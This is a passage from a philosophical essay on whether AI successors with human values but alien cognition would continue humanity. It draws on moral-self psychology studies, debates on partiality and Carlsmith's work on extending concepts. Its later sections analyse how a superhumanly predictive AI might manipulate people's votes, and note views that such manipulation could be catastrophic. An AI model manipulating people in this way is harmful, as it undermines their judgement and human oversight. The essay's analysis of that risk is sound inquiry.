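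Moral traits also ranked highest in the remaining two experiments, which used souls and reincarnation. When 118 people chose which of two traits would survive rebirth, they picked honesty in 89 per cent of the pairs that included it and intelligence in 38 per cent. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report that they successfully replicated the 2014 work.

None of these imaginary patients closely resembles either successor. Jim lost the ability to judge right from wrong as well as his concern for others, whereas Successor A may understand human morality perfectly well. The changes in the patients' thinking were also much smaller than Successor B's. The largest of them, complete amnesia, raised the average from 2.3 to 3.7, more than half as much as losing a conscience did. Someone who learned that Successor B has no inner speech or memories of past events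 might think a great deal had been lost.

### Three diseases

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people who knew someone with one of three degenerative diseases. Most described a spouse or partner they saw every day. The first disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, damages the front of the brain and tends to make people dishonest, tactless and less able to sympathise. The second, Alzheimer's disease, is best known for destroying memory. The third, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), mainly takes away control of movement and served as the comparison.

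| Average answer | ALS (58 patients) | Alzheimer's (114) | Frontotemporal dementia (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How deep the changes go (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Harm to daily functioning (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The bottom row shows that the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so the families of patients with frontotemporal dementia were not just reporting a more severe illness.

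The two dementias differ much as the two successors do. A man with frontotemporal dementia may remember his wedding and find his way home, but no longer mind that his wife is crying. Like Successor A, he has kept much of his old way of thinking without the concern that went with it. A woman with Alzheimer's may forget the wedding and still try to comfort her husband. She still cares about the same things, as Successor B would, although her husband can no longer follow her thoughts.

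Real patients often change in several ways at once, and many people with Alzheimer's become less kind as well as forgetful. Strohminger and Nichols therefore asked how much each patient had changed in 15 moral traits, such as loyalty and compassion, and 15 others, including intelligence and imagination. They estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted a change in perceived identity, holding the others constant. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The figure was 0.15 for language problems and close to zero for amnesia and the non-moral traits.

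These results don't show that memory makes no difference. Among the Alzheimer's patients, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28. If memory had no effect, chance would produce an estimate that far from zero about one time in ten, so Strohminger and Nichols did not count it as significant. But a sample of 114 patients could easily miss a moderate effect. In addition, the same relatives rated both moral change and identity change, and a wife who feels that she lives with a stranger may remember her husband as kinder than he was.

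The diseases also take abilities away, whereas Successor B is as capable as any human and only works differently. Frontotemporal dementia weakens self-control and removes concern for others without supplying new goals, but Successor A has plenty of goals. The survey is therefore better evidence that people care about losing someone's kindness than that they would accept a strange but competent mind to keep that kindness.

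### Changes for the better

Jim and the dementia patients changed for the worse. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tested whether the direction of a change affects whether people think someone is still the same person. Gage was an American railway worker who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848, and whose friends said afterwards that he was "no longer Gage". Tobia gave 140 people a version of the story in which either a kind man becomes cruel or a cruel man becomes kind. They then took sides between Art, who thinks that one person has changed, and Bart, who thinks that the original man has died and someone else has taken his place.

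On a scale from 1 (Art is right) to 7 (Bart is right), the average rating was 3.26 when Gage became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. The two changes were equally large, so the size of the change cannot explain the difference. But both averages were closer to Art's view, and they differed by only about a third of a standard deviation.

Tobia found a similar gap using one of Parfit's cases. A young Russian socialist who will inherit land signs it over to the peasants, and makes his wife promise to hold him to it if his ideals fade. Years later he asks her to release him. People were more willing to call the old man a different person in this version (3.63) than in a reversed one, where he first opposes giving the land away and later wants to (2.85).

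De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, attribute the asymmetry to a belief that everyone has a good true self. People think a cruel man who becomes kind is more truly himself, but a kind man who becomes cruel is no longer the same person. If people see humanity in the same way, they will think it became more fully itself by abolishing slavery, though a Greek slaveholder might have seen abolition as a loss. They might also accept a successor with different values if they thought those values were better than ours. This may be part of why successionism appeals to people who expect AIs to be morally superior.

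This makes judgements about Successor A harder to interpret. Someone who says that humanity ended when the engineers took over may mean little more than that flooding the town was wrong. But the direction of a moral change does not fully explain judgements about identity. The project summary *Investigating the Moral Self* cites a 2016 study by Prinz and Nichols in which moral changes in either direction disrupted identity more than memory loss did. It also reports that people with more psychopathic traits gave moral information less extra weight, or none, when judging identity. So how much a change of values seems to matter depends partly on the judge's own values.

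### Not himself, or somebody else?

Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, object that these experiments confuse identity with similarity. People who say that Jim is no longer Jim may mean only that he is very unlike his old self, as a woman with a cold might say she is not herself today. Conversely, identical twins can be so similar that nobody can tell them apart, but they are still two people.

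De Freitas and colleagues answer that similarity cannot explain Tobia's result, because Gage changes by the same amount in both directions. They add that the families of brain-damaged patients seem to mean what they say. In their reply, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept that people see kindness as a person's most important feature, but deny that people think someone who loses it stops existing. If surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's dead body, we would give the patient a new name and a new legal identity, but we don't do this when Bob turns cruel.

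A later experiment supports them on this point. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, gave the Gage story to 301 people and found Tobia's gap again, with averages of 3.32 and 2.65. They also asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. After the researchers excluded a few people who answered three or more, 92 per cent said one when Gage became cruel and 93 per cent when he became kind. Almost everyone also agreed that the man who left hospital had once had the opposite character. Many people who leaned towards Bart therefore did not literally believe that a man had died.

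Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, reasoned that people who thought a loved one had become someone else would feel different duties towards that person. They asked 290 Americans to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them. Eighteen per cent said that neither patient was the person they loved when the two were otherwise unchanged, compared with 40 per cent when both had lost their moral conscience. Participants then chose which patient should get the only dose of a cure. Everett and colleagues conclude that ordinary judgements track something like personal identity and not just similarity.

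Their test is not decisive, because duties to someone can weaken even when that person remains the same person. A man may feel he owes less to a brother who has become violent, without doubting that this is still his brother. Starmans and Bloom are probably right that most people do not think a change of values literally ends a person.

This matters a good deal if "continuing humanity" means that humanity still exists, and much less if it means preserving what people had reason to care about. A wife can agree that her husband is still alive and still feel that she has lost most of what she married. Strohminger and Nichols found that moral change in patients was associated with damage to their relationships, and that perceived change of identity statistically accounted for all of this association in their model. Urminsky and Bartels argue that when most people think about identity over time,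 they usually have more in mind than the strict question of existence. This fits Parfit's view that identity is not what matters in survival.

### From a person to humanity

Counting people is easy in the Gage story, because one man goes into hospital and one comes out. Humanity has no single body to follow. When the last resident dies, the successors are already living by the river. Successor A and Successor B are both new populations descended from the old one, so strict counting gives no reason to prefer either.

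A group can continue after all its members have been replaced. A monastery, for example, may be on its fortieth generation of monks. Most people would call it the same monastery if the monks switched from Latin to another language but said the same prayers. But people might say the monastery had closed if the same monks kept the Latin and the buildings but turned the place into a casino.

The psychologist Fabio Sani and his colleagues study perceived collective continuity, the extent to which people see their own group as a single thing moving through time. Sani, Bowe, Herrera and colleagues (2007) built a two-part questionnaire about nations. One part covers cultural continuity, the belief that a people has passed its values, beliefs and traditions from one generation to the next. The other covers historical continuity, the belief that the periods of a people's history connect, so that each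 event leads to later ones.

Both successors could have historical continuity with humanity, since humans made them and handed over the world peacefully. Successor B has far more cultural continuity, because it holds the residents' values and looks after their graves. The questionnaire also has an item on whether a people has kept its "mentality", which could mean either its outlook or its way of thinking. The distinction matters little for a nation, because all its members think with human brains, so studies of nations cannot show how people would react if a group kept its values but changed its kind of mind.

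People may also see continuity because they want it. Sani, Herrera and Bowe (2009) found that Spaniards who had just thought about their own deaths saw Spain as more continuous than other Spaniards did. A dying humanity would have a similar motive to see itself in whatever came next. The AI researcher who said the human spirit would live on in machines trained on human text may have been right, but the thought is also consoling.

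### An experiment on the two successors

A survey that asks only whether AI should replace humanity cannot separate likeness in values from likeness in thinking, because respondents have to imagine the successor. One may picture a cold machine with alien goals, and another a kind robot that thinks much as people do. Their answers would differ even if they agreed about what matters.

A better experiment would describe one of the four successors in the grid to each participant. The successors would differ only in thinking and values, and the conditions that the thought experiments hold fixed, such as consciousness and a peaceful succession, would stay the same. Participants would answer three questions, one for each sense of continuing humanity, because a single question would risk the confusion that Starmans and Bloom describe.

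If a small study found no difference between Successor B and the ordinary descendant, that would be weak evidence that none exists. Researchers would need about 390 people for each successor, or nearly 1,600 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They would need about twice as many to test whether familiar thinking matters more when values are shared, if the difference in its effect was also 0.2 standard deviations.

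Participants would also have to say what they thought each successor was like, because many would probably assume that a mind without inner speech could not love its young, even if the description said it did. They would then rate Successor B lower for lacking a value it has. Adding a successor with values that participants thought better than their own would show whether Tobia's effect extends to whole populations.

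Existing theories of identity make different predictions about these successors. If people consider moral character essential, they should judge that Successor B continues humanity nearly as well as the ordinary descendant. Chen (2017) proposes that the more causal links a feature has with a person's other features, the more it defines that person. A mind's way of remembering and representing the world affects almost everything about it, so on this account Successor B might seem much further from humanity. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose argue from three studies that purpose, not morality, directly drives judgements of identity. That would count against Successor A, whose purpose is rivers, even if it treated everyone decently.

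### How much weight the judgements deserve

Whether humanity still exists may be partly a matter of convention, and if so, how people use the word is good evidence. Popular opinion is weaker evidence of what people have reason to care about. Tobia notes that if the direction of a change, for better or worse, is irrelevant to identity, the Gage effect reveals a distortion in people's judgements, but if it is relevant, the judgements may be picking up something real. We cannot tell from the experiments which reading is right.

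The reactions of families are stronger evidence than answers about Jim. They had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier, on average, and knew from experience what they missed, though part of what they missed was being loved. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that moral traits matter so much because we keep track of people to know whom to trust and cooperate with. After the last resident dies, no human will need to trust Successor A or Successor B. If people put kindness first only because of that need, it would be odd to apply their ranking to a world without humans. But many people would still want the dogs to have kind neighbours, which suggests that they also value kindness for other reasons.

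The families were also judging someone else, whereas people choosing a successor are deciding which parts of themselves should survive. Strohminger and Nichols think that memories may matter more to the person who has them, since losing them might leave her more lost than her friends would notice. However, Everett and colleagues cite later work in which moral traits also came first when people judged themselves. A woman who would forgive her husband for forgetting their wedding might still be distressed to learn that she was about to forget it, and humanity might feel the same about a successor that kept all its promises but could not remember the past as people do.

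## Is likeness of mind a reason for favour in itself?

People who would mind losing their memories, even if they stayed kind, seem to care about how they think as well as what they value. That might give them a good reason to want successors who think as humans do, or they might just be attached to what is familiar. To find out which, we have to compare two successors with the same values, only one of which thinks as humans do.

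### Two heirs with the same values

Suppose the last residents can leave their town to either of two civilisations. One is Successor B. The other is like an ordinary human descendant in everything except birth, because humans built it, just as they built Successor B. Its members remember floods in scenes, talk to themselves while they work and hear a tune one note after another. Both civilisations would save the library, the dogs and the graves because they cared about them, and the members of both would be equally happy. Someone who favours the humanlike successor could argue as follows:

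1. The two successors have the same values, descent and welfare, and differ only in how they think.
2. It is reasonable to prefer the humanlike one.
3. A reasonable preference rests on some difference between the options.
4. So the humanlike successor's way of thinking is a reason to prefer it.
5. This reason does not depend on anything else that the way of thinking brings with it.
6. So likeness of mind is a reason for favour in itself.

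Many people would share the preference for humanlike minds, but Hanson would call it partiality towards one's own group, so it needs a defence. It might also be a mere taste. A diner can reasonably choose soup over salad without thinking soup deserves favour, but such a taste would be a poor reason to deny anyone a world. The hardest claim to establish is that likeness matters in itself, because a humanlike mind brings other things with it, such as good company.

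Haslanger (2009), in *Family, Ancestry and Self*, describes a similar choice. Someone has to place a newborn with one of two couples, the Abbots or the Babbots, who have the same income, values and personalities and live in similar houses. The baby is the Abbots' biological child. Haslanger agrees that the baby should probably go to the Abbots, but she points out that the reason may be their rights as parents rather than any benefit to the child. If the Abbots do not want to raise the baby, the Babbots seem perfectly acceptable. So even when two options match in almost every way, the reason for a clear preference between them may not be the one it seems to be.

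### Loyalty to one's own kind

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of favouring human beings in *The Human Prejudice*. He thinks it is enough that humans matter more to us than other creatures do. For example, when people hear that human beings are inside a burning building, they send all the help they can without first asking how rational or self-aware the victims are. Williams does not claim that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view.

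Critics call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that the two work differently. When racists have to justify themselves, they make false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. He admits that the attitude could still be a prejudice.

He then imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their customs. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea that people already use without naming it. If the aliens went further and concluded that the universe would be better without humans, people who relied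 only on universal principles might have to agree. Williams writes that the only question left at that point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu rejects this loyalty in a reply that Grau (2016) quotes at length in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. He thinks what matters is being a person, which means having capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. Species membership is only a matter of chromosomes and who can breed with whom, facts he considers arbitrary. He also changes the story of the fire, in a passage that Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) repeat in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*. If everyone in the building were permanently unconscious, far fewer people would want to send every available rescuer, although the victims would still be human.

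In another of Savulescu's examples, people discover that half the population is made of silicon rather than carbon. He expects they would hardly mind, and concludes that species does not matter to them. Grau replies that the example counts only against the biological idea of a species. People had an idea of human beings long before anyone knew about genes, and they would apply it to their silicon neighbours too.

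Grau's reply seems to support the case for the humanlike successor. If people call anyone human who seems human to them, they might use the word for a being that dithers, daydreams and tells jokes, but probably not for Successor B. However, the silicon people in the example have always been everybody's colleagues and spouses, so we cannot tell whether their neighbours accept them because of how they think or because of the life they have shared.

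Williams's example of the aliens does not isolate likeness of mind either, because the resisters are defending their customs against somebody who wants to remove them. Successor B wants to keep the library open, so residents who resisted it would be defending only a way of thinking. Loyalty to a group does not obviously extend that far. Williams compares the resisters to Basque separatists, who are loyal to the Basques and not to everyone who thinks like a Basque.

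Grau also quotes Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose views Williams was attacking. Singer answered that he would be on the side that does what is right. In the matched comparison both successors do what is right, so his answer gives the residents no guidance. They might ask instead which successor an ideally impartial observer would choose. Williams distrusts such observers because he thinks anyone who felt all the suffering in the world as vividly as their own would want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that he has left out the world's happiness.

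Williams may well be right that human concerns need no outside justification. If so, the residents can start from what they care about, including their own kind. But they still have to ask whether they would endorse a particular preference after reflection, just as a racist who starts from what he cares about does.

### Seeing oneself in one's relatives

The philosopher David Velleman gives a reason for valuing likeness that does not involve taking sides. In *Family History* (2005), he argues that it is wrong to conceive a child with sperm or eggs from an anonymous donor, because the child will grow up without knowing one of its biological parents. People find it hard to see themselves by looking inward, and Velleman thinks relatives are the closest thing they have to a mirror. In a passage that Haslanger quotes, he compares life without any known relatives to "wandering in a world without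 reflective surfaces". A boy might recognise his own stubbornness in his father before he could describe it. A written profile of the father would not be enough, because the most important resemblances are hard to put into words.

Successor B might seem to live in such a world, because it could read every diary in the library and find nothing that resembled its own thinking. A member of the humanlike civilisation, by contrast, could recognise in one of them its own habit of rehearsing arguments.

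Haslanger, who has two adopted children, thinks Velleman greatly exaggerates the importance of biological relatives. Friends, adoptive families and characters in novels also show people what they are like. Some self-knowledge must come first, because someone who knew nothing about herself could not tell who resembled her. People also tend to see the likenesses they expect. A friend once told Haslanger that she looked a lot like her son Isaac, which nobody had said before. The friend explained that Isaac is Black and Haslanger is white, and that people let skin colour hide the other similarities.

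The research Haslanger cites does not suggest that adopted people lack a secure sense of themselves. Carefully controlled studies found no significant differences between adopted children and matched children living with their biological parents. Among adults, most of the differences researchers found were linked to whether people had searched for their birth relatives. Those who had searched had lower self-esteem and more symptoms of depression, though nobody knows whether this was a cause or a result of searching.

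Her point about other mirrors applies to Successor B, which can compare itself with its own young. If having such different ancestors made it unhappy, that would be a difference in welfare, which the comparison already excludes. Velleman also values ancestors because they give people a story to belong to. He traces his discontent and his love of home to great-grandparents who emigrated from Russia, but admits the connection is imaginative speculation. Successor B could tell a similar, and possibly true, story about the people who built it.

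The residents might learn more about themselves from humanlike minds than their successors would. An old man could come to understand his late father's temper by watching a humanlike neighbour get angry. But he can also watch other humans, and Successor B might notice things about him that no human would. In any case, likeness would matter here only as a means to self-knowledge, which both successors already value.

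### Resemblance without a shared history

Most people think it is right to favour some individuals over others. Pugh and colleagues describe a pier with two people drowning on one side and one on the other, and a rescuer who has time to help only one side. Normally she should save the two. If the one person is her brother, she may be allowed to save him instead. She would have no such excuse if the one person were a stranger of her own race or sex.

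According to Pugh and colleagues, the philosophers Niko Kolodny and Samuel Scheffler think a connection justifies partiality when it is a relationship with value of its own, beyond anything useful that comes of it. Resemblance alone does not meet that standard. Two women in different countries may make the same kinds of mistake in arithmetic and remember their childhoods in the same sort of detail, but neither owes the other anything extra. If a widower met a woman whose mind worked exactly like his late wife's, he might be shaken, but she would not be the person who had sat up with him when he was ill.

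A shared history, by contrast, can justify partiality without much resemblance. The brother on the pier may have had a stroke that changed how he speaks, remembers and plans, but he is still her brother, and she may even feel that she owes him more.

Pugh and colleagues apply this to humanity by imagining a human and a benevolent alien, both persons, in separate rooms of a burning building, and a rescuer with time to save only one. They find it at least plausible that the rescuer may choose the human. They base this on the biological and cultural history that humans share, rather than on species membership. Humans developed the abilities that make them persons through that history, and no other species took part in it.

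They call the resulting reason very weak, since it applies only after the rescuer has met her duties to everyone as a person. They offer it tentatively and note that Scheffler himself doubts whether partiality towards humanity makes sense on his account.

Humanity has much the same history with both successors, so a shared history is no reason to prefer one to the other. But Successor B inherited our values, while the humanlike successor inherited our way of thinking, which took millions of years to develop. An inherited resemblance may matter more than one that arose by chance, just as a grandmother's ring matters more than an identical ring from a shop.

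### Understanding and company

Likeness of mind might also help the residents understand their successors, or make the successors better company. Such a benefit gives the residents no reason to prefer the humanlike successor if Successor B, which has all our values, would want the same benefit and could provide it in its own way.

Successor B would want mutual understanding, because people do. It might understand the residents very well, and it could tell them what it planned to do and which of their concerns had counted, but they could never follow how it had reached its decision. They could argue with the humanlike successor about a dam and see where they disagreed. The residents would have good practical reasons to want a successor they could understand, because they could catch its mistakes. Many people also value understanding those close to them for its own sake.

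Shared values may also not be enough for humans and aliens to live together. Williams notes that even if both accepted the same moral principles, those principles would not necessarily determine how they should share a life. He imagines kind, helpful visitors who want to live rather closely with us, but whose faces, if they are faces, seethe with what look like worms. Humans might reasonably prefer a non-aggression pact and some distance.

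Successor B could have a milder form of this problem. It might make every decision about the town before breakfast, which would frustrate a resident who likes to think aloud. But people don't need to think alike to enjoy each other's company. Many residents probably love their dogs, whose minds are much less like theirs than a spouse's is, though few would want only dogs for company.

Understanding and company are therefore real reasons to want humanlike neighbours, but much weaker reasons to want humanlike heirs. Once the last resident dies, no resident is left to be lonely or confused, and the members of each civilisation would still have one another. Some people would still want to be understood after their deaths. A poet among the residents might want future readers to feel the cold of the river as she had felt it. Successor B could learn everything about what her poem meant to her and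 still not feel that cold as she had.

Her wish to be understood favours the humanlike successor. Successor B values being understood as people do, so it would share her wish, but it could not fulfil it for her.

### Keeping a way of seeing

People see a river from one bank at a time, and a smell may remind them of an old flood. If no mind ever saw or remembered in these ways again, something would have ended, even if nothing bad had happened to anyone.

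One reason to care whether human ways of seeing survive is that they are good. They make music and certain jokes possible, and perhaps a kind of tenderness that depends on replaying the past. But on this view, a different way of seeing could be worth as much. Successor B's view of the whole valley at once may have a beauty that no human can imagine. Someone who wanted only the best ways of seeing to survive might choose Successor B's over the human ones.

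The other reason is that these ways of seeing already exist and are ours. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of attachment in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. As Pugh and colleagues explain, he thought people could reasonably keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. Suppose builders could put up a finer Great Pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one. Besides its beauty, the old pyramid has value as the particular thing it is, and this may be reason enough to leave it standing. Cohen called this particular valuing. He used the term personal valuing for cases where a thing matters because of its connection to someone, as a worn dining table matters to the family that has always eaten at it.

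Cohen applied both ideas to human beings. He would not have wanted to remove all our bad features, even if genetic engineering could eliminate envy, because they are part of the package we cherish. He thought we should preserve human beings partly because they have a certain kind of value, and partly because "they are us". He accepted that a replacement may be good enough to justify the loss, but thought it would still be fitting to mourn what had gone.

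Critics suspect that such attachment is only a bias towards whatever exists. If the residents had always thought as Successor B does, they would probably want to keep that way of thinking instead. Cohen could accept this, since every family can be attached to its own table without believing it is the best. But then his reason applies only to those who have the attachment, and an alien choosing an heir for the town could ignore it.

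Cohen's view also faces a difficulty specific to successors. The humanlike successor's members are new minds, just as a copy of the old table is a new table. The human minds that exist now will end whichever successor takes over, so if people cherish particular minds, the humanlike successor preserves no more of them than Successor B does.

However, a way of thinking may be more like a language than a table. A language survives when its last speaker teaches it to a child, even though the child is a new person. The humanlike successor could keep human thinking alive in the same way, because it got its methods from us. A civilisation in another galaxy that happened to think as we do would not keep our thinking alive, just as a chance resemblance to another language would not save a dying one.

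If the residents cherish human thinking in this way, Successor B does too, because it shares their values, and it would be sorry to see human thinking end. It might describe human thought superbly, as a scholar might document a dying language, but it still would not think as humans do. It could raise a few humanlike minds to continue the tradition. If it were asked to choose between itself and the humanlike successor, it might agree with the residents that the humanlike successor had something it lacked.

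Likeness of mind can matter even when both successors have the same values. Its importance still comes from human values, because it depends on people valuing their inherited way of thinking for its own sake.

### The case for variety

People also value variety, and this can count against likeness. Humans have thought in roughly the same way for many thousands of years. A humanlike civilisation would continue that, while Successor B would bring a way of thinking that may never have existed before. Even Williams, who defends the human prejudice, calls insects "truly wonderful" for their diversity, though he denies that anyone can say it is simply better for one kind of animal to flourish than another.

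How strongly variety favours Successor B depends on whether one counts the kinds of mind that exist over all of history or at a single time. Choosing Successor B would add a second kind of mind to history, which choosing the humanlike successor would not. But at any time after the handover, the town would have only one kind of mind, whichever successor was chosen.

The residents would need both successors to have variety at any one time, perhaps with a town for each. The two might also catch each other's mistakes, as doctors with different training sometimes do. Since both successors share our liking for variety, each would have some reason to want the other nearby. The humanlike successor might build minds like Successor B's out of curiosity, and Successor B might raise humanlike minds so that someone could enjoy the music in the library.

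If the residents could leave the town to only one of them, the appeal of variety would conflict with their attachment to their own way of thinking. Someone who loves old things might choose the humanlike successor, and someone who loves new things might choose Successor B. Both tastes are human, and there seems to be no reason why everyone should rank them in the same order.

### What favouring our own kind of mind would cost

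The most defensible version of the claim that kinship counts in itself is narrower than the argument for favour suggested. On this version, people have a reason to want the way of thinking they inherited and have lived by to continue, even apart from any good it does. The reason depends on that history as well as on likeness, so only those who have the history have the reason. It would not justify favouring a mind that resembled ours by chance.

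What someone gives up by favouring a similar mind depends on how much weight they give to likeness. If likeness is only a tie-breaker, like the weak partiality that Pugh and colleagues describe, they give up nothing in the matched comparison. But a tie-breaker would almost never decide a real choice, because real options are hardly ever equal. For example, if Successor B would save one more dog, the residents would have to choose Successor B.

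If likeness of mind had more weight, it could justify real losses. Suppose that each civilisation would have ten billion members, that the value of a future is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and that likeness of mind adds 1 per cent to the total. The residents would then have to choose the humanlike successor even if 90 million of its members, more than the population of Germany, had lives barely worth living, while everyone in Successor B's civilisation flourished. If a flourishing life counts as 1 and a life barely worth living as about 0, the humanlike future is worth 9.91 billion × 1.01, or just over 10 billion, and Successor B's is worth exactly 10 billion.

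Favouring likeness could also have ugly consequences among humans. Some people have no inner speech, and some cannot form mental images. If likeness of thinking counts in itself, a rescuer who can form mental images would seem to have a small extra reason to save others who can. Almost everyone would reject that. A defender could reply that people cherish human thinking as a whole, with all its variations, and that everyone within the human range carries it on equally. That protects people who think unusually, but the defender then has to explain why small differences within the range don't matter if larger ones outside it do.

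Giving likeness no weight also has a drawback. Savulescu allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Someone who agreed could not object to a better replacement by saying that something irreplaceable would end with us. Cohen could choose the replacement and still mourn what was lost.

Likeness of mind seems to deserve a small weight, enough to choose the humanlike successor when everything else is equal or nearly so, but too little to justify leaving millions of people worse off. If the residents left the town to Successor B, this weight would also give them a reason to ask it to let a few of its young learn to think as humans did.

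## Does likeness of mind keep values intact over time?

The comparison between Successor B and the humanlike successor assumed that both would keep human values for as long as they existed. Likeness of mind would matter much more if it made this more likely. Human values don't answer every question in advance, so any successor will have to apply them to situations that no human ever faced. Two minds that have agreed about every case so far can disagree about the next one, as Wittgenstein's pupil and his teacher did about how to continue a number series past 1000.

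For four hundred years, either successor would keep the promise about the graves by clearing the moss, mending the wall and stopping the dogs from digging. If it then learned how to rebuild a dead person's mind from bones, letters and diaries, the humanlike successor might decide that looking after the dead means leaving them in peace, while Successor B might decide that it now means reviving them. The residents never imagined this choice, so they left no instructions about it.

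### Extending a concept

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), thinks that much of philosophy consists of extending concepts to new cases. Philosophers start with confident judgements about familiar cases, look for a principle that fits them and try it on stranger ones. They then revise the principle or the judgements until the two agree, which they call reflective equilibrium. AI researchers face a similar problem when a system is given examples unlike those it learned from. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, expects advanced AIs to face such cases constantly, because their abilities and the world around them will both be new.

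One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will disagree about this, but so might people who start from the same values and refine them differently. He suspects there may be no single correct way to refine them. People may still want to settle the question in their own way because it is theirs, even though they could not describe that way in detail.

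A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose two minds share the same twenty firm judgements about how to treat people and animals, none of them about pigs in laboratories. They are choosing between two principles. One forbids painful experiments on any creature that can suffer, and it conflicts with three of the judgements. The other makes an exception for animals and conflicts with only one. Each mind counts a principle's conflicts, adds a penalty for each exception, and chooses the principle with the lower total. If a mind sets the penalty at 1, the principle with the exception scores 2 and the one without it scores 3, so the mind allows painful experiments on pigs. If it sets the penalty at 3, the scores are 4 and 3, so it forbids them. The twenty judgements don't determine what the penalty should be.

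A flood can settle a disagreement between engineers about a dam's strength, but no comparable test will show a mind that it was too reluctant to make exceptions to its moral rules. Carlsmith therefore thinks that teaching a machine to do ethics as people do may be less like teaching it mathematics, where all rational beings might arrive at similar methods, and more like raising it in a culture.

How a mind thinks could affect how heavily it penalizes complicated principles. People may like short principles partly because they forget long ones. Successor B could remember ten thousand exceptions without effort, so it might see little reason to avoid them. Unfamiliar thinking could therefore gradually lead to unfamiliar values, even in a mind that began with ours.

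Successor B is defined as holding human values faithfully, even after reflection. This leaves open how likely a mind with unfamiliar cognition is to meet that definition, and how anyone could tell. If humanlike minds are much more likely to hold human values this way, people who want their values to last have a practical reason to prefer them.

### A near-match for honesty

A successor may not need to extend concepts exactly as humans do. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which overlaps heavily with honesty, and that refines its concepts by "schmilosophy", a slightly inhuman version of philosophy. By human standards, this AI would not be honest in every conceivable situation, but it might be honest in all the situations that matter.

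Humans already live with differences like this. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) describes Bob and Sally, who both care a great deal about honesty and disagree only about some far-fetched cases. Someone who trusts Sally with an unusual decision has a little less reason to trust Bob with it, but their disagreement is no reason to expect Bob to lie.

The effect of these differences depends on how the concept and the method of refining it combine. Suppose schmonesty permits one kind of misleading truth, such as telling a man that a house has never flooded without mentioning that it is only a year old. A mind with a human tolerance for exceptions might leave this one alone, while a mind that dislikes exceptions might conclude that all misleading truths are acceptable. It can also be hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the concept or the method.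 Two philosophers who disagree about a white lie at a deathbed may have started with different concepts of honesty or refined the same one differently.

Carlsmith thinks a rough match is enough for many purposes. Killing everyone, for example, is plainly unacceptable under any concept close to ours. Borderline cases are also often less important. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, but the features that make her unsure also mean it has less of what she values in living things. He expects the match to matter most where recognising the right answer takes careful reflection and a mistake would be hard to undo, and his main example is manipulation.

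### Persuasion beyond human skill

Suppose three hundred residents are still alive and have to vote on whether to move the town uphill. Successor B thinks they should move, but it does not want to manipulate them.

In familiar cases, it agrees with them that it must not lie about the risk of flooding or drug the water supply, and that it may publish its measurements. Emotional speeches are harder to judge. When a mayor describes a drowned child, some people think she is helping voters understand the danger, and others think she is bypassing their judgement.

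Successor B can also predict how each resident will respond to each wording. It knows that one man will vote to move if he hears about the cemetery first, and to stay if he hears about the cost first. Both points are true and relevant. A human campaigner could tell him what she thought important and leave the decision to him. Successor B knows how he would vote after anything it might say, or if it said nothing, so it cannot leave the decision to him in quite the same way.

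The idea of manipulation can be extended to this case in several ways. If manipulation means getting someone to act on false or irrelevant considerations, Successor B may mention the cemetery first. If it means controlling someone's decision, then either order is manipulation, and perhaps silence is too. If it means influencing someone in a way he would resent if he knew, the answer depends on the man. The lie and the drug are wrong on all of these readings, so Successor B's good conduct up to now cannot show which reading it will follow.

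Successor B could ask the residents, but Carlsmith gives three reasons why that may fail. The situation may be too complicated for any human to understand, there may be no time, and the answer may depend on how the question is worded. If Successor B knows that one wording will get a yes and another a no, it has to decide what counts as manipulation before it can ask.

The humanlike successor would have an advantage here. It could imagine being the man and learning later why he had heard about the cemetery first, and its discomfort would probably resemble his. But human experience offers little guidance about persuasion with so much foresight. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be able to predict and control people's responses far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. Because its mind is like the residents', the humanlike successor would be more likely to extend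 the concept as they would if they could follow the case, but this likeness can't provide an answer if their own way of reflecting would not produce one.

A mistake would also be hard to notice, because a person who is skilfully manipulated thinks he has simply changed his mind. Carlsmith finds it plausible that systematic manipulation of humans by AIs would be an existential catastrophe, a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's future. He would postpone some difficult questions, such as policy on settling space, until AIs that safely follow instructions can help people with them. The question of manipulation may not be able to wait that long, because those AIs could already manipulate the people they were helping. After the last resident died, the question would come up again whenever older members of Successor B's civilisation talked to their young.

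### When nobody corrects the successor

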